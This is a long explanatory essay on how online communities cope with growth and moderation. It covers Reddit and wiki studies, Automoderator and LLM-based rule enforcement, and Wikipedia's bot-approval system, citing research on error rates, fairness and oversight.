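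A surge like this lasts about 12 hours. When a community grows permanently, moderators get no such relief, and people who don't know the local norms keep arriving. Regulars on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, used to complain each September about the new university students. In the early 1990s the internet provider America Online connected its customers to Usenet, and newcomers began arriving all year round, which the regulars called the "Eternal September".

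Many newcomers mean well. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 40 leaders of subreddits, Mastodon-like servers and fan wikis. One ran a wiki that documented trends, where an influx of new people wrote articles about their own personal style. The leaders had to make a rule against these articles because they described things that didn't exist, which made the wiki less reliable.

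Growth also makes it harder for moderators to rely on unwritten agreements, because a new moderator can't look up a conversation from two years ago. One wiki leader told Kiene, Hwang and colleagues that a major reason for one of the wiki's biggest rule changes was to write down rules the team already followed. A Reddit moderator described rewriting the rules to match how the team had been applying them.

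### The iron law of oligarchy

Growth may also change who holds power. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that as even democratic organisations grow large and complicated, a few leaders gain control over how decisions are made, then use it for purposes that differ from what the members want. He called this the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few.

Wikis looked like a possible exception to Michels' claim, because their software allows any number of administrators and, on most wikis, anyone can edit the pages where the community discusses its rules. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested the claim on 683 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), using records from 2004 to April 2010. The sample was roughly the largest 1% of Wikia's wikis by number of contributors.

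Shaw and Hill made three predictions about what would happen as a wiki gained contributors:

- The wiki would become less likely to appoint new administrators.
- Administrators would make more of the edits to pages about running the wiki.
- Administrators would undo more edits by experienced contributors.

The last prediction was meant to detect leaders whose aims differed from the members'. To exclude most spam and vandalism, Shaw and Hill counted people as experienced only if at least five of their edits had survived and no more than a quarter had been undone.

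All three predictions held. Each rise of about 2.7 times in the number of contributors (one log unit) cut the odds of appointing an administrator in a given week by 19%. Tenfold growth would cut them by 38%. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, appointed no administrators after late 2005, although it kept gaining contributors until the records ended.

However, the 0.81 figure compares wikis with equal numbers of pages, administrators, current editors and current edits. The contributor count includes everyone who ever edited, so of two wikis that are equally busy today, the one with more contributors has lost more of them. Busier wikis were much more likely to appoint administrators. If contributors, pages, current editors and edits all grew 2.7-fold together, the coefficients imply that the odds of an appointment would rise by about 15%. Administrators would still become scarcer relative to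 contributors, but the wiki would not be closing its leadership to new people.

The other two effects were small. Doubling the number of contributors was associated with about 2% more edits by administrators to the pages about running the wiki, and 3% more reversals of experienced contributors' work. Shaw and Hill write that a 1% rise in contributors is associated with a 5% rise in reversals, but this seems to be an error, because their coefficient of 0.045 implies a rise of about 0.05%. They acknowledge that the differences are fractions of an edit per week, which members might not experience as a stark shift.

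The data also don't show people's motives. Administrators may appoint few colleagues because they want to keep their power, or because nobody else wants the job, which seems to be the case on several large Wikipedias. When an administrator undoes an experienced contributor's edit, the two probably disagree, but either could be right. Shaw and Hill didn't measure the quality of articles or the satisfaction of members, so they couldn't tell whether concentrated power did any harm.

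Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer wikis, but a study of servers for the video game Minecraft offers some support. Administrators had more power in larger communities and in those with more regular players, according to the earlier study cited in *Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) cites Shaw and Hill as finding that most projects become oligarchic over time, but the average effects Shaw and Hill found are too small to support so strong a claim.

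From the first day, founders of online communities usually have enough power to change the rules alone, so concentrated power isn't always a result of growth, even when it looks like oligarchy. The founder of one wiki in Kiene, Hwang and colleagues' interviews, for example, returned after six months away, decided that the rules had become too lax and changed them without consulting the other administrators.

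### How r/NoSleep absorbed a flood of newcomers

r/NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories, has a norm that newcomers are almost certain to break. Everyone must write as if the stories were true, so even complimenting the author on a "nice story" is against the rules. The subreddit took four years to reach 240,000 subscribers. On 7 May 2014, Reddit's staff began subscribing every new user to it automatically, and the number of subscribers doubled in less than a month.

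*Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) draws on interviews with 12 people involved with r/NoSleep, including its founder and three other moderators. It suggests that the community survived a surge of newcomers because its moderators were well organised, ordinary members enforced the norms, and software limited the damage.

The subreddit had about a dozen moderators when the surge began. They used a private subreddit to comment on one another's draft announcements and enforced the rules so consistently that one moderator felt like a "jerk" for removing praise. Members downvoted some comments that broke the illusion until Reddit's software hid them, and reported others to the moderators. The Automoderator filter caught straightforward violations. Another tool limited each person to one story a day, and the comment box displayed a reminder of the rules.

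These measures depended on one another. Voting hides the right comments only if enough voters know the norm, and reports are useful only if a moderator reads them. Because members could hide bad comments within minutes, the moderators didn't have to get to each one immediately.

The strictness had drawbacks. After the influx, the moderators explicitly banned stories about supernatural creatures such as vampires, to keep newcomers' stories believable. This annoyed experienced writers who thought they could make such stories convincing. One writer who disliked the tighter rules said he now contributed less often, and another member found the comments less natural than those elsewhere on Reddit.

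One success can't show which of the three measures mattered, since r/NoSleep had all of them at once and the researchers had no failed community to compare it with. Only one interviewee described himself as a former member, so the study may have missed the people who disliked the changes most. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill also warn that strict rules that help during a surge may deter newcomers once growth slows, and may be hard to relax by then.

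A larger study suggests that r/NoSleep's survival wasn't a fluke. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed 45 million comments from r/NoSleep and nine other subreddits to which Reddit began automatically subscribing new users. The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about a third of a point around the time of the change, then rose to slightly above its original level over the following year. Complaints about bad posts became a little rarer, and the subreddits' language did not become more like that of the rest of Reddit.

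These are imperfect signs of health. A comment can score higher simply because more people vote, and newcomers can't miss what the community was like before they joined. Reddit probably also chose subreddits that were already doing well. Months in which moderators deleted more than about 10% of comments had higher average scores. Lin and colleagues also credit strong moderation with keeping complaints down, but that association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

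Subscriber numbers also overstate how much growth r/NoSleep's moderators had to handle. After an initial jump, the number of people commenting each month grew by only about 8% in the year after the change, compared with 203% in r/dataisbeautiful, a subreddit for charts. Most of r/NoSleep's new subscribers may never have posted or commented, so its experience is weaker evidence about a community where every newcomer takes part.

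### Do larger communities have more rules?

Larger communities generally have more formal rules, according to Frey and colleagues, who compared about 67,000 subreddits, 9,900 Minecraft servers and 45 unofficial servers for the online game World of Warcraft. They counted written rules on Reddit and World of Warcraft, and plugins on Minecraft. Plugins are add-on programs that can, for example, create ranks of administrators or restrict who may enter.

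Communities with more regular participants also tended to have more rules or plugins. Older World of Warcraft servers had more rules, but older subreddits had fewer, and on Minecraft age alone made no clear difference. The Reddit result may be misleading, because Frey and colleagues counted only rules that moderators had entered through a fairly new feature, and some older subreddits kept theirs elsewhere. Size, age and participation together explained only 17% of the variation among subreddits and 11% among Minecraft servers.

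The study contains less about formal roles. About 91% of the written statements regulated behaviour, and the rest had other functions, such as defining terms, declaring values or creating positions. Most statements set out what people should do without naming a penalty. Frey and colleagues also tried to predict a community's kinds of rules from its size, age and participation, but their models fitted poorly.

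No particular rule or role therefore stands out as a mark of success. Having rules doesn't guarantee success, since a founder can write them before anyone joins. The median subreddit in the sample had seven rules, yet in nearly four-fifths of the subreddits no one made five or more comments in a month. Where rules and participation go together, the rules may have helped the community grow, or growth may have created problems that called for rules.

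Leaders also adopt rules for reasons unrelated to growth. Some operators of Mastodon-like servers told Kiene, Hwang and colleagues that they had copied a well-known server's entire rulebook, partly to convince other operators that they were responsible and shouldn't be cut off. Shrinking communities may loosen their rules. When a television series ended and activity in its subreddit collapsed, the moderators discussed allowing memes and fan fiction.

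### Three ways to handle the extra work

A growing community can add moderators under the same head, split into semi-independent units, or ask more of its ordinary members.

| Way to grow | Who handles the extra cases | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| More moderators under one head | Recruits who answer to the same person | One person's bad decision affects everyone |
| Semi-independent units | Each unit's own moderators | A few people take over or neglect a unit |
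| More work for members | People who vote and report | Members overlook cases or misjudge them |

Adding moderators under one head moderator keeps the rules uniform and is the least disruptive choice if the head is competent. r/NoSleep's team grew faster after the surge. But new moderators can't protect a community from a bad head who can remove them, as happened in r/Art. The head can also become a bottleneck, because every rule change has to wait for them even if twenty people share the moderation queue.

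Splitting keeps each group small enough for informal agreement. Community Data Science Collective's *Why do people participate in small online communities?* gives the example of r/python, a programming subreddit with a smaller counterpart for beginners, r/learnpython. One moderator in Kiene, Hwang and colleagues' study helped run two question-and-answer subreddits, one strict and one relaxed, so that people could choose between them. After a split, a bad leader harms only one community, provided the same person doesn't run them all. That is a reason for Reddit's limit on how many large communities one person can moderate.

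A small group can take over a unit and run it for its own benefit. Political scientists call this capture when it happens to a state, and *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* applies the idea to Wikipedia's Serbo-Croatian editions. Neglect can be just as harmful. On one fan wiki, administrators were lax about discriminatory abuse until the team was overhauled. In a subreddit for exchanging goods by post, moderators did so little about scams that members voted in new moderators.

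A company that lets each department oversee its own AI agents takes the same risk. A sales department with a deadline might stop requiring approval for bulk emails, and nobody outside the department would know until an agent had written to every customer.

Giving members more of the work is attractive because the number of helpers grows with the community, but their attention doesn't spread evenly. Lin and colleagues found that as the ten subreddits grew, commenters gathered around a smaller proportion of posts. If voting and reporting follow the same pattern, members will examine popular posts many times and barely look at the rest. Newcomers can also outvote the people who know the norms. When r/NoSleep's subscribers doubled in a month, about half the potential voters were new.

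Members who do this work rarely gain much authority. None of the communities that Kiene, Hwang and colleagues studied gave members a binding way to influence leaders' decisions. Some Reddit moderators consulted members anyway, partly because they feared losing their most knowledgeable contributors. The new moderators of the subreddit for exchanging goods hold polls on unpopular rules. When a poll ends in a near tie, as many do, they wait a month and ask again.

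## What changes when software does much of the moderating?

A growing community can also hand more of the moderating to software. Bots took about three-quarters of the logged actions in the subreddits that Li and colleagues studied. Communities differ in how much say people keep over what the bots do.

### One post under three arrangements

Suppose a gardening subreddit forbids threats, and its filter looks for the phrase "kill my neighbour". The filter would also match a post that asks, "What will kill my neighbour's ivy?"

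In the most cautious arrangement, the software flags the post and a person decides. The question stays up and also appears in the moderation queue, where a moderator sees that the gardener wants to kill a plant and approves it. If nobody checks the queue for two days, the delay doesn't harm the gardener, but a real threat would also stay up for those two days.

Alternatively, the software acts and a person can reverse it. The filter hides the question immediately and puts it in the queue. A moderator who checks within the hour can restore it with little harm, but if the check comes two days later, the gardener has probably asked somewhere else.

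A third option is for the software to remove the post without adding it to the queue, so that nobody reviews it unless the gardener appeals. A newcomer may not notice that the post is gone, or may not think it worth complaining about. This arrangement takes the least work, but the moderators may never learn that their filter treats posts about ivy as if they were about people.

The choice between flagging a post and hiding it first matters most when nobody gets round to looking at it, which is common in a team short of time. Flagging is the safer default for posts that do little harm in a day or two, such as one with a badly formatted title. Hiding first makes more sense for threats or posts that reveal someone's home address.

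A community can combine these arrangements. On Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG undoes the most obvious vandalism by itself, while other software flags doubtful edits for people to check. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) call this algorithmic triage. They note that fully automatic systems are useful only against clear-cut misbehaviour, because their judgements are too uncertain in most cases.

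### From keywords to intent

Before 2015, Reddit's volunteers moderated mostly by hand, according to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024). As the site grew, there were too few volunteers to enforce the rules, and in 2015 Reddit officially adopted Automoderator, which some subreddits had already been using as an independent bot.

Automoderator's great advantage is that a moderator who can read its patterns knows exactly which posts they will catch. But it can flag a question about killing ivy as a threat, and it would miss the threat "Somebody should bury him under his own compost" because that sentence contains no forbidden phrase.

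Many subreddits also use it to block accounts that are new or have little karma, a score based on other people's votes. This stops a lot of spam, but it also blocks newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers", as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*.

In August 2026 Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, in which a large language model judges whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, explains that moderators still write the rules and choose whether Rules Hub sends a suspected violation to the queue, filters it or removes it automatically. These options roughly match the three arrangements for the ivy post. Moderators can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and can read the logged reasons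 for the system's actions.

Moderators from more than 700 communities tested Rules Hub over several months. Reddit then made it available to newly created subreddits and planned a wider release for later in 2026, but said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Scott reports in *Reddit mods* that one moderator complained Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, though this is a second-hand account of one subreddit.

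Reddit plans to move Automoderator's enforcement work to Rules Hub and two other tools but keep its remaining functions, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). The company promised not to change any subreddit's existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators.

The trial was large, covering 700 communities, but Horne, Hutchinson and The Next Web give no error rates, so their accounts don't show how often the software was right. Moderators deciding whether to let Rules Hub remove posts automatically would want to know at least what share of harmless posts it removes and what share of rule-breaking posts it misses.

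### How accurately can a language model apply a community's rules?

In an early test, *LLM-Mod* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of several subreddits and asked it to judge 744 posts. The model wrongly flagged 46 of the 600 acceptable posts (about 8%) and caught only 62 of the 144 posts that broke a rule (43%). GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model from 2022 and is now badly out of date.

The model was better at catching violations that contained telltale words. One history subreddit bans hypothetical questions, and the model could spot those containing "what if". It did worse when a violation depended on what the writer believed. r/ChangeMyView requires people to hold the opinion they post. The model accepted a post arguing that running is the best exercise, although the writer attributed this view to a friend and seemed to prefer weight-lifting.

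The violations were harder to detect than average because the researchers left out those a keyword filter could catch. They also wrote some of the posts themselves and generated others with ChatGPT. Today's models are far more capable, so the 43% is mainly of historical interest.

When violations are rare, however, harmless posts can still make up a large share of what a model flags. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts break a rule. A model with GPT-3.5's error rates would catch about 22 of them but also flag 73 of the 950 harmless posts, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. A much better model that caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless posts would still be wrong about one flagged post in six. That is tolerable if a moderator reads the flagged posts, but if the model removes them automatically, a subreddit with 1,000 posts a day would lose nine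 or ten harmless ones daily.

It is also unclear which decisions a model should match to count as accurate, because moderators of the same subreddit disagree on somewhere between an eighth and a quarter of cases. Even a model that always matched the majority view would often differ from the moderator who handled the case. Matching 85% of past decisions could be close to the best possible result in one community and a poor result in another.

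Newer work suggests that a good result in one community may not carry over to another. Kim and colleagues compared subreddits in 2025 and found that communities enforced rules that looked the same quite differently, for example because they tolerated different language. A model could therefore understand "be civil" very well and still misapply it in a subreddit where the regulars insult each other affectionately.

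Moderators also apply rules more flexibly than the wording suggests. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms for *Collective Intelligence Online* (2026), and spoke to 26 moderators and 13 members. One subreddit that banned self-promotion allowed it on "Promo Fridays". A group discussing UFOs had a channel for conflict, where moderators relaxed the rules to keep arguments from spreading elsewhere. Moderators in the study often looked beyond the post itself, sometimes elsewhere on the internet, like the Reddit moderators who leave the queue to read more about a case.

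Some of this is easy to fix, for example by adding "except on Fridays" to an instruction. It is harder to write down everything a moderator knows about a long-running feud, and a model given only the latest comment can't take the feud into account. Errors of this kind come partly from what the software has access to, so a better model may not remove them.

Google's Jigsaw unit, which took part in the study, has built a prototype that scores comments against guidelines that moderators write in plain language. Abonizio and colleagues say its quality was hard to judge because good benchmarks for rule violations were lacking outside areas such as toxic comments. A team considering such a tool should probably trust a test on its own posts more than a developer's general accuracy figure.

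### Why automation need not reduce human work

The best evidence from Reddit suggests that human moderators do more once a bot takes over the easy cases. He, Hong and Raghu (2025), in *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, studied 156 subreddits that adopted bots and found that volunteers then did 20.9% more policing, such as removing posts that broke the rules. The increase was mainly in policing subjective rules. In larger communities, volunteers also gave more explanations and suggestions, and volunteers were more likely to stay on after the bots arrived.

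The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. The subreddits adopted Automoderator at different times in 2013 and 2014, so in any month some had it and others did not yet. If human policing rises more in the first group than in the second over the same period, the bot may be the reason. The comparison controls for lasting differences between subreddits and for changes that affected all of Reddit.

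The study can't rule out every other explanation. Moderators decide when to adopt a bot, and a team may adopt one just as it starts enforcing its rules more strictly. The researchers also counted moderators' public comments rather than the removals themselves, so a team that began to announce its removals more often would look as if it were removing more.

The size of the increase is uncertain too. *Man or Machine?* (Becker, 2022) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which found 20.2% more corrective work and 14.9% more explanations. In that version, the increase in policing could plausibly have been from 2% to 46%. There was no clear increase in small communities, and the extra explanations faded after a few months.

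Still, bots may leave people with as much work as before, partly because moderators often have a backlog. Suppose 1,000 posts a day break the rules and a team has time to deal with 300. A filter that removes the 500 most obvious ones leaves 500, which is still more than the team can handle. The moderators work as long as before, although far fewer bad posts stay up.

The remaining cases also tend to take longer. Qinglai He, who led the study and moderated r/dataisbeautiful, the subreddit for charts, told Becker that its first rule required high-quality work. The moderators mostly didn't use bots to enforce this rule because quality is hard to define. Removing an ugly chart also requires more explanation than removing spam, since its maker may think it is good. Qinglai He and colleagues attribute much of the extra activity to this need to explain.

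Finally, software creates new work. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), moderators often have to review what Automoderator has removed or flagged and deal with complaints about it. Somebody also has to update the filter whenever the rules change or spammers learn to misspell a banned word.

More work isn't necessarily bad for volunteers. Many of the moderators Abonizio and colleagues interviewed found coaching members and shaping the community's culture the most meaningful part of the role, but had little time for it. If a bot lets someone spend the evening helping newcomers instead of deleting spam, they may moderate for as many hours and enjoy it more. This could explain why retention improved.

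The result may not hold for paid staff. Volunteers can spend the time they save however they like, but a company that buys software to save money may employ fewer reviewers. If it assumes the remaining cases will take no longer than the old average, it will employ too few.

### When Wikipedia's bot stopped working

A community that relies on a bot also has to cope when the bot fails. ClueBot NG, one of the most prolific anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these failures as natural experiments, comparing what happened to bad edits when the bot was running and when it wasn't.

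While the bot was down, edits took almost twice as long to be reverted, or undone. A smaller share of the edits made during those periods was reverted at first, but Wikipedia's other defences, including its human editors, eventually caught up, so the bot's main contribution was speed.

For edits that the bot would have caught, the delay was probably longer than the overall average suggests. That average also includes edits that people would have reverted anyway, and there is less reason to think those took much longer to revert. A reader who opened an article during an outage was therefore more likely to find an obscenity in it, even if someone eventually removed it.

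It is encouraging that editors caught up, but this depended on people who still knew how to find vandalism without the bot. ClueBot NG was fairly new in 2011. If a bot has handled nearly everything for ten years, the volunteers who used to do the work may have left without being replaced. A team could test whether it can still manage without its filter by switching it off for a quiet afternoon, with everyone ready to help, instead of waiting for it to break down during a surge.

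Software can also take over when human moderators are unavailable. A moderator from an area prone to natural disasters told Abonizio and colleagues that a hurricane could cut off the whole moderation team at once. The moderator thought an overzealous AI moderator would be acceptable then, because the alternative was no moderation.

### How flags changed the treatment of newcomers

Flagging leaves the final decision to a person, but it changes which cases that person looks at. Wikipedia's editors can't check every edit, so they use clues about who made an edit to decide which ones to check. A manual for Wikipedia editors advises people hunting for vandalism to "consider the source". New and unregistered editors break the rules more often, but if everyone watches them, their innocent mistakes attract attention while bad edits by established editors go unnoticed. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call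 people who get this undue scrutiny "overprofiled".

They examined whether software flags reduce the problem. From January 2019 to March 2020, they studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia that used RCFilters, a tool that highlights edits a machine-learning system rates as likely to be damaging. The system scores each edit, and the tool flags those that score above a fixed threshold.

That threshold allows a fair comparison between flagged and unflagged edits. If the threshold is 0.60, an edit that scores 0.61 is hardly more likely to be damaging than one that scores 0.59, but only the first gets a flag. If editors revert edits just above the threshold noticeably more often than those just below it, the flag is probably the reason.

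Flagged edits were reverted more often, and the effect was especially strong for edits by established editors. This makes sense because people were already checking newcomers' edits, so a flag added little information, while a flag on an established editor's edit drew attention to something they would probably have skipped. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can make moderation fairer, but that this may depend on which clue editors relied on before.

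The improvement came largely from catching more bad edits by established editors. That added scrutiny does little to help newcomers whose harmless edits are reverted.

Fair moderation also doesn't necessarily mean reverting the same share of each group's edits, a standard known as demographic parity. If 10% of newcomers' edits and 2% of veterans' edits are damaging, a perfect moderator would revert five times as large a share of the newcomers' edits. The researchers therefore also checked how often other editors undid a reversion, as a sign that it had been unfair. Reversions of flagged edits were less likely to be undone. That could mean they were better decisions, or that other editors hesitated to contradict a decision the software seemed to support.

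The comparison at the threshold also can't show whether the scores themselves are fair, because it involves edits with nearly the same score. If the system scores newcomers' harmless edits too high, more of them will cross the threshold and be flagged, and the comparison won't reveal it.

### One instruction, thousands of decisions

Automation also shifts power within a moderation team from the people who decide single cases to the people who write the rules. When people decide every case, someone who writes a bad rule still needs colleagues to apply it, and they can hesitate or make exceptions. If Ana bans "threatening language" and Ben finds the ivy question in the queue, he will leave it up. If Ana instead puts the phrase in a filter that removes posts automatically, Ben has no part in the decision.

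This can happen without anyone intending it. Horne says some Automoderator rules may be years old and written by people who have since left the subreddit. Such a person no longer has any formal power over the community, but their judgement may still decide more cases in a week than any current moderator does.

Technical skill also matters, because Automoderator's more complicated patterns look like computer code, and a moderator who can't read them can't properly check them. A team of ten moderators with equal rights may still depend on the one who understands the filter. Rules Hub should help, since its instructions are written in ordinary English that any moderator can read.

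But an English instruction doesn't fully determine what the software will do. If the instruction is "remove threats", whether a joke about compost counts as one depends on the language model. Reddit supplies the system, so a new version of the model could treat thousands of jokes differently without any moderator changing the instruction. Moderators who had tested the rule before the update might not know that it now worked differently. It would be sensible to rerun the rule on the same set of old posts after every update and check which decisions had changed.

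A change to an automatic rule deserves a second reviewer more than most individual posts do. Suppose a filter catches 50 posts a day. A mistake in its wording could affect 1,500 posts in a month. A second moderator might need 20 minutes to test the wording on old posts, but far longer to review all 1,500. Similarly, English Wikipedia's volunteers approve bots before letting them run freely.

The same is true of AI agents. An engineer might add one line to a company's settings that allows agents to delete temporary folders without asking. The programmers who used to refuse doubtful deletions would no longer see the requests. If the company has 200 agents, they could make more deletions under that line in a morning than all its programmers used to decide on in a month, so the engineer shouldn't be able to add it alone.

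### Finding errors that nobody reports

When software removes posts, moderators learn about its mistakes mostly through appeals, which can be very misleading. Suppose the software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 10% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 2% of the others, moderators receive 28 appeals and grant ten. If they count only those ten mistakes, they will estimate an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

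People who leave quietly are easy to overlook. Wikipedia gained tools that helped its editors reject bad contributions quickly, and Halfaker et al. identify those tools as one of the key causes of the encyclopedia's declining ability to keep newcomers. An editor who rejects a clumsy first edit with one click may be right about the edit, but won't see the loss if the newcomer would have written 50 good articles and instead never comes back.

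Logs let moderators find errors, but reading through 10,000 correct removals is tedious, and a moderator who reads only the first page will mostly see the most recent removals. Checking a random sample is more reliable. If 1% of removals were mistakes, a sample of 300 would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time, so finding none is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. Checking 300 removals at half a minute each takes two and a half hours, which a team could spread over a month.

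The team should also sample posts that the software left up. Members' reports reveal some of the violations it misses, but those reports can be as lopsided as the flagging in Big Issues Debate may have been. Small samples can be misleading. If one in 100 of the remaining posts breaks a rule, a moderator who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no violations.

Another method is to write test posts with known answers, much as Kim and colleagues did with their invented comments about moderators. A team could put 50 comments it wants to keep, including polite criticism of the team, through a private subreddit with the same settings. This can uncover a mistake before it affects anyone, but only if somebody thinks to test for it. The person who wrote the instruction is probably the worst person to write the tests, because they are likely to overlook the same exceptions they missed in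 the instruction.

Whoever checks the sample should decide each case before seeing what the software did. In *LLM-Mod*, the model flagged a harmless joke about being gay, then dropped the flag as soon as a researcher told it the joke wasn't discriminatory. People can be swayed just as easily. A moderator who opens a post already labelled "removed for threats" may see hostility in a question about ivy.

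## How has Wikipedia divided authority over its bots?

A volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, must approve the particular job a program will do before it may edit articles on English Wikipedia. The group has existed in some form since 2004, which makes it an unusually long record of a community deciding which programs may act on its pages and who may stop them. Bots made about 15% of the edits across all language editions of Wikipedia in 2014, according to *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016).

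### From request to approval

Adam Shoreland, an employee of the Berlin organisation Wikimedia Deutschland, went through the process in 2013 with a bot called Addbot. At the time, the text of each article contained hidden links to articles on the same subject in other languages. A new database, Wikidata, had begun to store these links centrally, and Shoreland wanted Addbot to remove the ones Wikipedia no longer needed.

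*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how Shoreland got approval for the 32nd task he requested for Addbot. On 14 February, he filed a public request that set out each step: the bot would check whether Wikidata included an article, find the links stored there, and remove those links from the article. Members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the request and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also asked other language editions for permission, and kept a public page showing where the bot would run and who had agreed. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia, and nobody raised a major objection.

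Most requests also involve a short trial. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, the operator must check the trial edits and repair any mistakes, and other editors can comment on the results. The group decides how long the trial lasts. In December 2008, for example, the operator of *Philosopher Bot* (2008), which moved articles between categories, got permission for 50 edits and had to post links to them afterwards. The group can skip the trial if a task is simple and uncontroversial, especially if it trusts the operator.

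Fifty edits are too few to reveal an occasional fault. A bot that damaged one page in 100 would get through the trial without a mistake about 60% of the time, and would then damage nearly 1,500 pages in a run as long as Addbot's. Reviewers can partly make up for this because they know the bot's rule and can work out which unusual pages might cause trouble.

Approval covers only the task in the request. In October 2023, an editor asked to use a bot to correct date formats in television templates (*Bots/Requests for approval/ButlerBlogBot 2*, 2023). A month later, the same editor had to file a new request for the bot to fix the formatting of writers' credits in episode lists, although this would affect only an estimated 10 to 15 pages a week (*Bots/Requests for approval/ButlerBlogBot 3*, 2023). The group approved both requests.

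Operators can fix bugs and make small adjustments without seeking new approval. But if a bot is approved to remove deleted categories from articles, its operator needs further approval before using it to remove deleted images. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, which doesn't give you the right to run people over.

Wikipedia normally bars unsupervised bots from some jobs, including correcting spelling. A misspelt word might be part of a quotation or somebody's name, and a program with fixed rules can't reliably tell. The community makes an exception for bots that undo vandalism because it has decided to accept some mistakes in return for speed.

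### Who can start a bot and who can stop it

No single person or group controls a bot on English Wikipedia.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Writing the bot policy | The community of editors |
| Approving a task | The Bot Approvals Group, after a public discussion |
| Giving the account its bot status | Any bureaucrat, at the group's request |
| Answering for errors and repairing them | The bot's operator |
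| Blocking the bot | Any administrator |
| Withdrawing approval | The Bot Approvals Group, after a public re-examination |
| Disciplining the operator | Wikipedia's ordinary procedures for disputes, not the group |
| Choosing the group's members | Editors discuss each candidate for seven days, then an uninvolved bureaucrat decides |

A bot's user page must identify its operator, who has to answer questions about its edits and fix its mistakes. Operators who ignore complaints can lose their approval. These rules prevent people from blaming the software and leaving others to repair the damage.

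Operators also can't use bots to gain powers they don't already have. Only administrators may run bots that can block users or delete pages. If an administrator loses those powers for misconduct, their bot loses them at the same time.

Several people must authorise a bot, but any one administrator can block it if it malfunctions or acts outside its approved task. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page, which editors are expected to try first under the policy.

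The difference makes sense because leaving a faulty bot running usually does much more harm than blocking a good one. A bot normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute, but it can still make 9,600 in eight hours, and somebody will have to undo them if they are wrong. Blocking Addbot by mistake would have left some redundant links in place for another day. Stopping a bot that fights vandalism does more harm, as Wikipedia found when ClueBot NG failed in 2011, but an administrator can lift a mistaken block.

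One person can block a bot in an emergency, but the block doesn't settle whether the bot should run at all. If the cause was a bug, the operator can fix it and carry on. If editors object to the task itself, they can ask for a re-examination on a public noticeboard, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval.

Approval can make a bot's mistakes harder to notice. Editors look for bad edits in Wikipedia's feed of recent changes, which by default hides edits from accounts with bot status. This keeps thousands of routine edits from crowding out other edits, but it also means a bot gets less scrutiny after its trial than during it.

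The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that in May 2007 an editor proposed deleting the page of the group that approves bots, arguing that the group had become a self-enforcing bureaucracy. The page survived, but the group began a trial of open membership for anyone who had programming and bot experience and understood the rules. The trial ended the following February, after a self-nominated member quickly approved a bot that broke the bot policy. This was only one incident, but it shows that requiring approval doesn't restrain operators much if they can make themselves approvers.

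### Do Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

Bots often undo one another's edits, and researchers have disagreed about whether this means Wikipedia has lost control of them. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, treating reverts as a sign of disagreement. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over that period, compared with three times for humans. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because bots edit much more than humans, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits.

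Tsvetkova and colleagues put more weight on the pattern of reverts. Pairs of bots tended to revert each other about equally often, sometimes for years, whereas among humans, one person usually kept reverting the other. The researchers concluded that bots designed to help Wikipedia could end up in continual conflict, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker looked at what the bots were doing. In one of their examples, an old title for the article on relations between Japan and the United States, written with a hyphen, redirected readers to the current title, which had a dash. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash, so the old title now led to another redirect instead of the article. A bot called Xqbot pointed the old title straight to the new one. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a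 second bot, DarknessBot, updated the old title's redirect again.

DarknessBot's edit returned the page to exactly how it was before Xqbot's edit, so by the usual definition it was a revert. But the bots were running the same code and doing the same job. Any disagreement was between the two people who had renamed the article, and even they may have been following a style guide that had changed.

Reverts like this were typical. Geiger and Halfaker collected data from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They sorted the reverts by matching phrases in the short summaries that bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples by hand. Maintenance of redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles. On English Wikipedia, half of these reverts undid an edit that was more than 138 days old, and in 93.2% of cases the other bot never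 reverted back on the same article. There were also real fights, including two cases in which a pair of bots each reverted the other 41 times on one article.

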